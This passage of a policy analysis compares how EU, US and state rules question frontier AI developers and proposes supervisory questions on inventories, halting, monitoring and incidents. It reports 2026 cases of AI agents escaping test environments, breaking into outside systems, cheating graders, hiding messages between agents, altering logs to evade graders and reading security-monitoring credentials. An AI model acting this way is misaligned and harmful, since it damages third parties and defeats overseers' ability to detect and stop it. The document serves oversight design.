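Who holds a model's weights matters because anyone with them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers would also have had to answer the survey before they finished a model, while the other instruments mostly apply at release or later. The survey was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule. Companies never had to file the quarterly reports.

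### What developers write for the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US proposal.

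A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The first of the code's two main documents is a form that, according to The Decoder's summary, covers facts about a model such as its architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Without waiting to be asked, developers give some items to companies that build on the model. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, they give the items meant for authorities only on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The form is roughly one very detailed row in a model inventory. It has the facts that an insurer needs from its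 supplier, but it doesn't list everything the developer runs.

The second document, for the most capable models, is a *Safety and Security Model Report*. The developer normally sends it to the AI Office before putting the model on the EU market. It has to explain:

- what the model can do and how it tends to behave
- why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
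- how the developer reached the decision to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced it
- how it identified, tested and reduced the risks, with results
- what independent evaluators found, or why there were none

The item on what would make the reasoning fail is excellent because a developer can't answer it well by describing a process. Suppose a developer considers a model safe because it scores badly on tests of planning cyberattacks. An honest answer might be that the conclusion would fail if users connected the model to better tools or gave it ten times the computing power. The AI Office could then ask whether either has happened since.

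The report should also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer with good average scores would then have to include any embarrassing examples that were drawn. Five is far too few to estimate an error rate, but enough for a reader to notice that a test was much easier than its name suggests.

Developers also write a framework that applies to all their most capable models. It lists the risk levels at which they will add safeguards and the people responsible. As part of this work, they have to consider what a model can do on its own. The European Commission points to several passages in the code on autonomous capabilities and the use of models as agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

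The reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of a model's dangerous capabilities could help criminals. But researchers can't tell the AI Office that a test is weak if they have never seen it.

### The Commission's power to ask

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 and relied on informal discussions before then. An official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act obliges them to publish (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

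The European Commission calls technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says that it may use its enforcement powers when dialogues are not enough. Those powers include demanding information, getting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring safeguards, restricting or withdrawing a model, and imposing fines.

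The rules for demanding information are in Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can request the documents a developer has to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- what information the Commission wants
- the deadline
- the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

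The letter sent to a developer therefore states the penalty, unlike the Supplement sent to insurers. The developer's lawyers may send the answers, but the developer remains fully responsible for them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

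The word "incomplete" in that list is important because many of the misleading answers in earlier examples were true but left something out, such as the accuracy figure that hid poor results for patients with dark skin. The Commission could argue that an answer like that breaks the rules, but its case would be much stronger if it had asked for results by group.

### The first requests, August 2026

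The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, who represents providers of such models. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that can't be right for the first ones, because journalists reported on them three days earlier.)

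Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The full text is not public, so her description is the best guide to what developers had to answer:

- How do you protect your models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model?
- How much access do you give outside evaluators, and what do you do with safety recommendations from outside the company?
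- How do you monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public?

The first question is unusual because it counts the model itself among the possible thieves. A conventional security questionnaire is designed for threats from intruders or dishonest employees, so a company could answer it well without considering whether an AI agent with access to its servers could copy the weights.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Only some developers of the most advanced models received requests, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A spokesman put the total at over 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. By October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic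 wegen KI-Angriffen* had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

It is less clear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested". But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The Commission can fine it for a misleading reply, but must issue a formal decision before it can fine it for not answering. Mondaq describes a similar distinction within the AI Act, but for AI systems, not models. Euractiv also describes two steps, in which a fine for not answering is possible only after a second request. The safest reading is that developers had a duty to answer but probably wouldn't have been fined for ignoring the first letter.

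The question had little practical effect, because every company answered. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission hasn't published them.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had asked whether the AI Office would use these requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. The August round, which went to dozens of companies, looks more like routine use. The article also notes that early inquiries under the EU's law on online platforms led to no fines in the first year but persuaded platforms to take the rules more seriously. The same could happen here, provided developers see the Commission follow up on weak answers.

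### The follow-up about incidents

The Commission next questioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, about agents that had left their test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen said the Commission sent these questions on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people who say the Commission approached the companies in October, so there may have been more than one letter.

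According to DN, which has the most detailed account of her remarks, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a spokesperson added a question about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

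These are mostly basic facts, and it is worrying that the Commission still needed them months later. Officials said in the summer that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also sent incident reports under the Act. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that these reports did not give a full picture, and that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

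If she is right, sending more questions will only partly help. A developer can't report a break-in that it hasn't noticed, and threatening a larger fine won't change that. The Commission would learn more by asking how the company learned of each incident and how long that took. If outsiders discovered four out of five incidents, the company's monitoring is poor, and the total it reports is almost certainly too low.

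The Act may also not cover these incidents, because the agents were in testing and the Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That interpretation seems sensible because the organisations whose systems were broken into suffered the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But a developer that disagrees may answer questions about its products fully and say very little about its internal research.

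Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### California and New York

Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose certain information without being asked. Both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on *large* developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

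California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it:

- sets and assesses *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are due
- secures unreleased model weights
- uses outside evaluators
- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

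When a developer releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which the public doesn't see. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. This is one of the first legal duties anywhere to report on internal deployment. Its weakness is that the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise it, and the law doesn't require it to report the number of internal users, the models' permissions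 or the tasks that they perform.

Developers also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
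- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Suppose an agent in a laboratory test breaks into another company and copies its customer files. If nobody is hurt and the damage is $2 million, the first three of California's reporting categories don't apply, and the developer could argue that the fourth doesn't either, so it might not have to report the break-in to the state. Under the EU code, the developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The other EU deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain other serious harms.

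California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it closely resembles California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners have long experience of reading companies' answers about models, although they know much less about frontier AI. Their experience may be a considerable advantage over sending reports to an emergency services agency, as in California, if the examiners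 and the new office's staff talk to each other.

### How good the answers are

Outsiders cannot judge the replies to the Commission's 2026 requests or OpenAI's answers to the FTC. The evidence on the quality of companies' answers comes from what they publish. It is mostly about how much they disclose, and it is much harder to study whether the answers are true.

The OECD analysed its first 20 reports in September 2025. The paper is a useful catalogue of what companies say they do, but it relies on their own submissions, so it can't show how often they follow these practices.

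Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is more critical. It scores developers' disclosure against 100 indicators, including training data, risks and use of the model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and the companies covered, so it doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. But the gap between IBM and xAI is too wide to attribute to the scoring, and some companies could clearly disclose much more than they do.

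Euractiv reported that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none, even though the EU's AI Act requires a summary. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

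### What the questions cover

The table below compares how thoroughly the main instruments' questions or required disclosures cover seven topics. "Much" means detailed questions or a specific duty to report, "some" means a general question, and a dash means little or nothing. The ratings are judgements of the subjects covered, not of the quality of the replies. The table leaves out the privacy questionnaire because it is about personal data, and the FTC's 2026 inquiry because its questions are not public.

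| Instrument | Inventory | Governance | Validation | Monitoring | Internal deployment | Security | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | – | Some | Some | Some | – | Some | Some |
| Future of Life Institute survey | – | Much | Some | – | Some | – | Some |
| FTC demand to OpenAI, 2023 | Some | Some | Some | Some | – | Some | Much |
| FTC chatbot orders, 2025 | – | Some | Some | Much | – | – | Some |
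| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Some | – | Much | – | – | Much | – |
| EU documentation form | Some | – | Some | – | – | – | – |
| EU framework, model and incident reports | – | Much | Much | Much | Some | Much | Much |
| EU requests, 2026 | – | – | Some | Much | Some | Much | Much |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | – | Some | Some | – | Some | Some | Much |

None of these instruments covers model inventory in much detail, although an insurance regulator starts with it. A developer may have dozens of model versions in training or internal use, each connected to different tools, but it usually reports on a model at release. An unreleased model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company could be more capable than any public model and appear in none of these documents. The Commerce Department's survey would have revealed the largest training runs in advance, but not what the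 company did with the models afterwards.

The instruments cover internal deployment a little better, mostly through general descriptions and summaries. They do not require a developer to list which internal agents can change its software, use its computing clusters or reach the internet, or to report how often people stopped one. Human review is another gap, which the table's columns partly hide. Developers may have to name the people responsible for risk, but they don't have to show how many errors those people catch or how long they spend on each decision. A state regulator can request override rates and review logs from a health insurer, but the instruments for frontier developers have no equivalent.

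## Rewriting the questions for a frontier developer

A supervisor could fill some of these gaps with questions that insurers and banks already answer about inventories, owners and review logs. Most of these questions need rewriting first, because they depend on assumptions about models that don't hold at a frontier developer.

### What does not carry over

An insurer usually builds or buys a model for one job. In its guidance for banks, the Federal Reserve says good model development starts with a clear statement of purpose. A validator can then judge the model against that statement. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It might draft letters for one customer and look for security holes in software for another, so its developer can describe its intended use only by giving examples. The supervisor will learn more by asking what the model could do with its tools and access,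 whatever task someone gives it.

The most serious harms also have no loss history. The car insurer can check its claims-scoring model against last year's investigations, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids to check a frontier model against. Developers test for dangerous capabilities instead. These tests are useful, but it is hard to know how closely the scores track real harm.

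In version 5.0, the NAIC limits Exhibit C to models in production. An insurer's model can do little damage before the company starts using it, but a frontier model can cause harm while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release, so a questionnaire about released products would not have covered it.

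Model versions also change within weeks. OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June, so an annual questionnaire would mostly describe models the company had already replaced. Finally, a model may behave differently when it treats its situation as a test. In one of the break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a research model attacked a real company while treating it as part of an exercise, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

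### Inventory

Insurers list the models they use. The bank guidance is a better starting point here, because the Federal Reserve describes inventories that include models under development. A frontier developer's inventory also has to deal with *checkpoints*, the saved copies of a model that a company makes during training and can run separately. There may be thousands of them, and a full list would help nobody. A workable request is:

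- "Which models and checkpoints, released or not, ran with tools in the past 30 days? Group them by family and name an owner for each family."
- "For each agent built on them, what can it read, change, spend and connect to, and which of these actions need a person's approval?"

A good entry for an agent might read: "This coding agent runs on research model R3 and is used by about 400 staff. It can start jobs on up to 64 chips by itself. A person approves changes to shared code. It has no direct internet access, but it can use the package server, which is connected to the internet." The last sentence describes a route by which the agent might reach the internet. Many people would leave it out because they think of the agent as "offline".

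The supervisor should pick a day, request the computing cluster's job records for that day and compare them with the list. Even a company searching urgently can miss a checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still running, with little traffic.

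An inventory is almost certainly incomplete if it matches the company's public product page or describes an agent's permissions as "standard research access". The supervisor can't tell from that phrase whether the agent can start a job, spend money or read another team's files.

### Governance

In the narrative form of Exhibit B, an insurer explains which role maintains its AI programme and what the board receives. A developer could answer both questions well and still have nobody on duty who would stop a dangerous run. The frontier version should be about stopping and restarting:

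- "Who can halt a training run, an internal deployment or a release without asking anyone, and when did each of them last do it?"
- "What does the person on duty have to do if she can't tell whether an alert is serious?"
- "Who approves a restart, and what must that person have seen first?"

Most companies will find the second question difficult. Since the breach, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it settles in advance what staff should do when they are unsure, as they usually will be when an alert comes in the middle of the night.

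As evidence, the supervisor should get the system log of the last halt, the written authority of the person who ordered it and the approval for the restart. The supervisor should also check when the halt happened. OpenAI paused part of its training after the breach, which shows that it can stop expensive work, but a halt that a company ordered before outsiders knew of a problem would be stronger evidence that its staff can act without public pressure. A developer with no past halt to show can halt a small run as a drill.

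"Our safety committee can recommend a pause at any time" is a poor answer. The committee may never have met at short notice, and the people it advises may be the ones who want to meet the release date.

### Validation

For each high-risk model, an insurer describes its tests for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination in Exhibit C. A frontier developer mainly has to show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and how far below the threshold it is if it hasn't. The supervisor could ask:

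- "For each threshold, which test result would make you treat the model as having crossed it, and when did you write that down?"
- "What is the best result anyone has obtained from this model, and with which tools, computing budget and number of attempts?"
- "What margin have you left for people who get more out of the model than you did?"
- "How many of the recorded successes and failures did someone check for cheating or technical faults?"

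The margin allows for *elicitation*, the work of getting a model's best performance through better instructions, better tools, more attempts or more computing power. A developer that does this badly will think its model is safer than it is.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and the model completes 34% in the ordinary test. That looks comfortable. But the UK AI Security Institute's tenfold increase in computing budget improved performance by 59%, and a relative gain of that size would take this model over the threshold:

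34% × 1.59 ≈ 54%

To leave room for such a gain, the developer would have to act when the ordinary score reached

50% ÷ 1.59 ≈ 31%

The 59% came from one set of tests and may be far too high or too low for another, so each developer should measure its own gain. It can run the same test at several budgets and give the supervisor all the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer hasn't found the model's limit, and "well below the threshold" is a guess. A single score with no budget attached is a poor answer because it doesn't show whether the score was still rising.

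The question about cheating matters because a score can overstate or understate what a model can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating. OpenAI found that its version of the grading software didn't check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so an agent that cheated could still pass. The score may therefore have overstated the models' skill at the assigned task. More importantly, it didn't show that agents on separate tasks could work together to break into another company, which somebody had to learn by reading the transcripts.

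A supervisor should also ask what a model does when it can't finish its task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the breach. A developer could include 100 impossible tasks in every test and report how often the model stops, asks for help or breaks a rule. OpenAI has since said it is training its models to stop safely in such cases, and a test like this would show whether the training works.

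### Safeguards and security

In the NAIC narrative form, insurers explain where an AI system departs from their established IT and data-handling practices, and why. This request transfers well to frontier developers. An auditor could ask, "In which settings do your models run without the safeguards that customers get, and what protects outsiders in those settings?"

Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, which is to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. After the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A developer that describes only the safeguards on its public product has therefore not addressed the more dangerous setting,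 where models are tested without them.

Three narrower questions cover containment, theft and misuse:

- "From inside each test environment, which services can an agent reach, and what can those services reach?"
- "Which people, programs and agents can read the weights of your unreleased models?"
- "How long did your best outside testers need to get past the safeguards on your public model, and what did you change afterwards?"

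To check containment, the supervisor should ask for a network map and the result of a connection attempt made from inside the environment that week by someone who didn't build it. The statement "The environment has no internet access" describes the design, which may differ from the actual setup.

The evidence for who can access the weights is an access list taken directly from the system, with a log of every access in the past month. A list of employees isn't enough, because programs also hold passwords and keys, and an agent that finds one can do whatever the program could. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems. If the developer replies that access is limited to those who need it, the supervisor still has to ask how many people and programs that includes.

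A useful report on public safeguards includes the attacks that worked. If a report lists none, the testers usually had too little time or skill.

### Monitoring of internal agents

For the car insurer, the main questions about monitoring are about thresholds and who receives the alerts. A developer should answer those too, but it should first answer a question about coverage: "For each kind of work, how many agent runs took place last month, and how many did a monitor check?"

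A single average could hide a gap here, as it did with the mole model. Suppose a developer gives these figures:

| Kind of work | Agent runs | Monitored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for staff | 900,000 | 855,000 | 95% |
| Training | 95,000 | 85,500 | 90% |
| Cybersecurity tests | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 940,500 | 94% |

The developer could truthfully report 94% coverage even though it monitors none of the runs in which it tells agents to break into systems. Before July, OpenAI similarly monitored many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach.

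Two more questions would show whether the monitoring works:

- "When you last planted forbidden actions among normal runs, how many did the monitor catch, and how long did it take a person to stop the run?"
- "Can an agent change the logs or reach the monitor?"

Speed matters more at a frontier developer than at an insurer. A model that drifts for a month costs an insurer money, but an agent can copy a password and pass it to hundreds of other agents within an hour. The question about logs is realistic, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from the grader. Axios reported that the secrets the models read included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

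The developer should provide the results of the planted test with times, and show that the logs are stored where agents can't write to them. "We monitor our agents' reasoning for signs of misuse" is a weak answer because it could be true even if the developer monitored only one run in a hundred.

### Changes

For a frontier developer, the Supplement's question on material changes should name the kinds of change: "Since the last full assessment, what has changed in the weights, computing budget, tools, permissions, safeguards or links between agents? Who decided that each change didn't need a new test?"

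The budget belongs on the list because developers often give internal agents a much larger one than customers get. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had let some of the agents involved use far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow. An assessment of the public products wouldn't have covered agents with budgets that large.

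Weights also change during a training run, and behaviour can change with them. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common over a run that contributed to the research model. An assessment at the start of that run would have been out of date by the end, even though nobody had released or renamed anything. Developers should therefore repeat a short set of behaviour tests at fixed points in training, such as after each tenth of the planned compute.

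The evidence is the settings file from the last assessment, today's settings file for comparison, and the test results from each point in the run. A developer that answers "We reassess our models before every major release" hasn't said what happens between releases.

### Incidents

In Exhibit C, insurers report regulatory actions over a model, and the checklist in Exhibit B covers how they track consumer complaints. Both depend on somebody outside the company noticing a problem. This is reasonable for a refused claim, since the customer will usually complain. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, so they would not have known to complain.

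Auditors should ask a frontier developer a wider question that requires dates: "List every case since January in which an agent reached a system, account or file outside its task, including harmless cases and cases during tests. For each case, when did it happen, when did someone first notice a sign of it, when did the people in charge understand it, and when did you tell those affected?"

The follow-up question is "What did you search to compile this list, and what did you leave out?" Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A developer therefore has to search all its records by machine and have people read what the search finds. It should give the supervisor the search method, the number of cases flagged and the reasons for dismissing any of them.

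The supervisor should also find out who chose the scope of any outside review. OpenAI had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour, but Forlini reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had first messaged each other in May.

A supervisor should worry if a developer answers, "We have had no reportable incidents." "Reportable" depends on a legal definition, and California's may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

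### Three incidents as a test

Three cases from 2026 give some idea of whether these questions would have worked. The first is the Hugging Face breach. The second is Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. In the third, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare portal, a website with statistics on Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. The dates below for the Medicare case are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

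| Case | Break-in | Developer understood | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

The delays suggest different weaknesses. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident but only three days to start telling people. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in and then at least another 29 to report it. If a supervisor had asked each company in early July only how many incidents it had suffered, both could honestly have answered that they knew of no break-ins at other organisations.

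Other questions would have done better, but none would have worked in every case:

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the test environment cut off from the internet?" | No | No | No |
| "What can the services that an agent uses reach?" | Yes | Probably not | No |
| "What happened when someone tried to connect from inside this week?" | Probably not | Yes | No |
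| "Which runs does no monitor check?" | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "Whom would you tell, how, and within how many hours?" | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means that a truthful answer would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure. The environment would probably have blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet. But the agents got software from a package server, which had internet access so that it could download new packages, and they got out through that server using previously unknown flaws. Although no questionnaire could have revealed those flaws, a question about connected services would have shown that the server linked the agents to the outside world, and a supervisor could have asked what would happen if it failed.

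The question about monitoring would have been even more useful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating the breach. Still, even a weaker monitor would have had a better chance of detecting the agents than no monitor at all.

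Axios reported that on 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty apparently had the authority to stop the test but decided they didn't need to. Asking "Who can halt a run?" would probably have produced a good answer and missed the problem. Asking what staff had to do when unsure would have revealed more. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage on 5 July didn't understand how important this was. A supervisor could have picked one odd observation from a research team's notes and asked who had heard about it since.

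In Anthropic's simpler case, the company and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, both thought the machines had no internet access, and the models were told the same. Both companies would have given a false answer in good faith. A connection test from inside the environment takes a few minutes and would have shown that the machines could reach the internet. This is a strong argument for asking for evidence in the question itself, since a question without that request would have left everyone more confident in something untrue. The case also shows why the inventory should include environments that suppliers run.

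The Medicare agent wasn't taking a cybersecurity test, so questions limited to such tests would not have covered it. Isolation would not have been a sensible requirement either, because the agent had to look up public statistics. The supervisor would have needed to ask which ordinary research tasks ran without monitoring or the safeguards in public models. Information Age reported that OpenAI found the break-in only through a later review of billions of runs.

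The question about notification fits this case best. OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the Australian agency didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after the email. A developer that had been asked in spring whom it would tell might have noticed that it had no suitable contact. Governments should answer the same question, because the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

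This test makes the questions look better than they are, because anyone can write a good question after reading the incident report. The monitoring question probably deserves the most credit, because an examiner who had never heard of AI agents might still ask which activities a control doesn't cover. The question about connected services takes more technical knowledge, though a competent network engineer would have thought of it. A good answer also achieves nothing by itself. If a developer had written in June that it didn't monitor its cybersecurity tests, someone at the supervisor would still have had to see the danger and have the power to act on it.

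### The case against a long questionnaire

The most serious objection to long questionnaires is that they reward paperwork. A developer with a large legal department can fill a hundred pages without making anything safer, while the few people who understand its security spend weeks checking the text. OpenAI's position before the breach supports this objection. It had a response plan for AI safety incidents and a tested isolated environment, and it had invested substantially in monitoring. On something like the insurance checklist, it could have cited a document and page number for each and looked very well prepared.

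Shortening the questionnaire helps. The modules above have about 20 questions, compared with roughly 190 in the European questionnaire for medical devices, and a supervisor in a hurry could start with five:

1. Which models and agents ran last month, and what could they reach?
2. Which of those runs did no monitor check?
3. Who last stopped something, and why?
4. What is the best result anyone has got from your most capable model on each dangerous test?
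5. What did you find when you last searched for incidents?

A well-run developer should already have the records needed to answer all five questions. If it takes six weeks to work out which agents ran last month, that delay is itself an audit finding. The supervisor should also accept exports from the developer's own systems instead of essays, because exports are quicker to produce and harder to polish. Some paperwork will remain, and a company could still produce neat records of a bad process. Whether an outsider can see enough of the underlying systems to detect this is a separate problem.

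The other objection is that fixed questions go out of date quickly. The NAIC went from version 5.0 of its Supplement to version 7.0 in less than three months, and already mentions "future iterations" in its timetable. Frontier AI changes much faster than insurance. Someone drafting questions in January 2026 might have asked carefully about whether people could misuse a model, but not about agents leaving each other messages in folder names, as OpenAI's did in July. Once the questions are in a regulation, adding one can take years. Meanwhile, developers will get better at answering the old questions, so their answers may improve while the risks shift to areas the questions don't cover.

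Part of the solution is to separate the questions that will go out of date from those that won't. "What can it reach?" and "Who can stop it?" would have made sense for a bank's trading software 20 years ago. Questions about particular tests, computing budgets or ways of hiding messages belong in an annex that the supervisor can change without a new rule, and each should have an expiry date. If nobody can explain after a year why a question is still there, it should be removed. Keeping the core wording fixed also lets the supervisor compare this year's answers with last year's.

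Answers go out of date faster than questions, and here event-triggered updates are the best remedy. The developer would correct the affected answers within, say, two weeks whenever one of these things happened:

- its agents began to use a more capable model than any in its last answers, released or not
- the computing budget for a group of agents rose tenfold
- an agent gained the power to spend money, change shared systems or reach the internet
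- the company switched off a monitor or safeguard
- another developer disclosed a serious incident

The last trigger could be the most valuable. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and identified all three of its own incidents by the following day. Some had gone unnoticed since April. Axios reported that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic chose to search its records, but another company might not have, so a supervisor could require every developer to search for the same kind of event and report what it searched, even if it found nothing.

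Triggers also have drawbacks. A developer that saves a new checkpoint every few days will send updates that nobody reads if the thresholds are too low. If they are too high, the developer will find reasons why each change falls just below them. Triggers also work only when someone notices the event, and in the Medicare case nobody at OpenAI did for almost two months. So the supervisor still needs the developer to search its logs again on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if nothing seems to have happened.

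## Getting at the evidence inside a frontier developer

Even if a developer searches its logs every three months, someone outside the company has to check the search. Insurance examiners have a legal right to check an insurer's records. Under the NAIC's Model Law on Examinations, which states have adopted in broadly similar forms, an insurer must give examiners free access to its books, records and computer files at reasonable hours. Examiners can question its officers under oath, and the state can suspend the licence of an insurer that refuses. The law also keeps the examiners' working papers confidential, so the insurer has less reason to withhold documents.

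Most people who review frontier developers see only what the developer lets them see. The US government tests models under agreements with the companies, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new ones in May. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in AI oversight. The European Commission is the main exception, but it has had enforceable powers to demand access only since August 2026. Testers who work by agreement can still do excellent work, but the developer can decline to invite them back.

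### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer published what it promised | Whether the documents are true and complete |
| Queries to the model | Whether this version gives dangerous help when someone asks in these ways | Whether other wordings, better tools or further training would get more |
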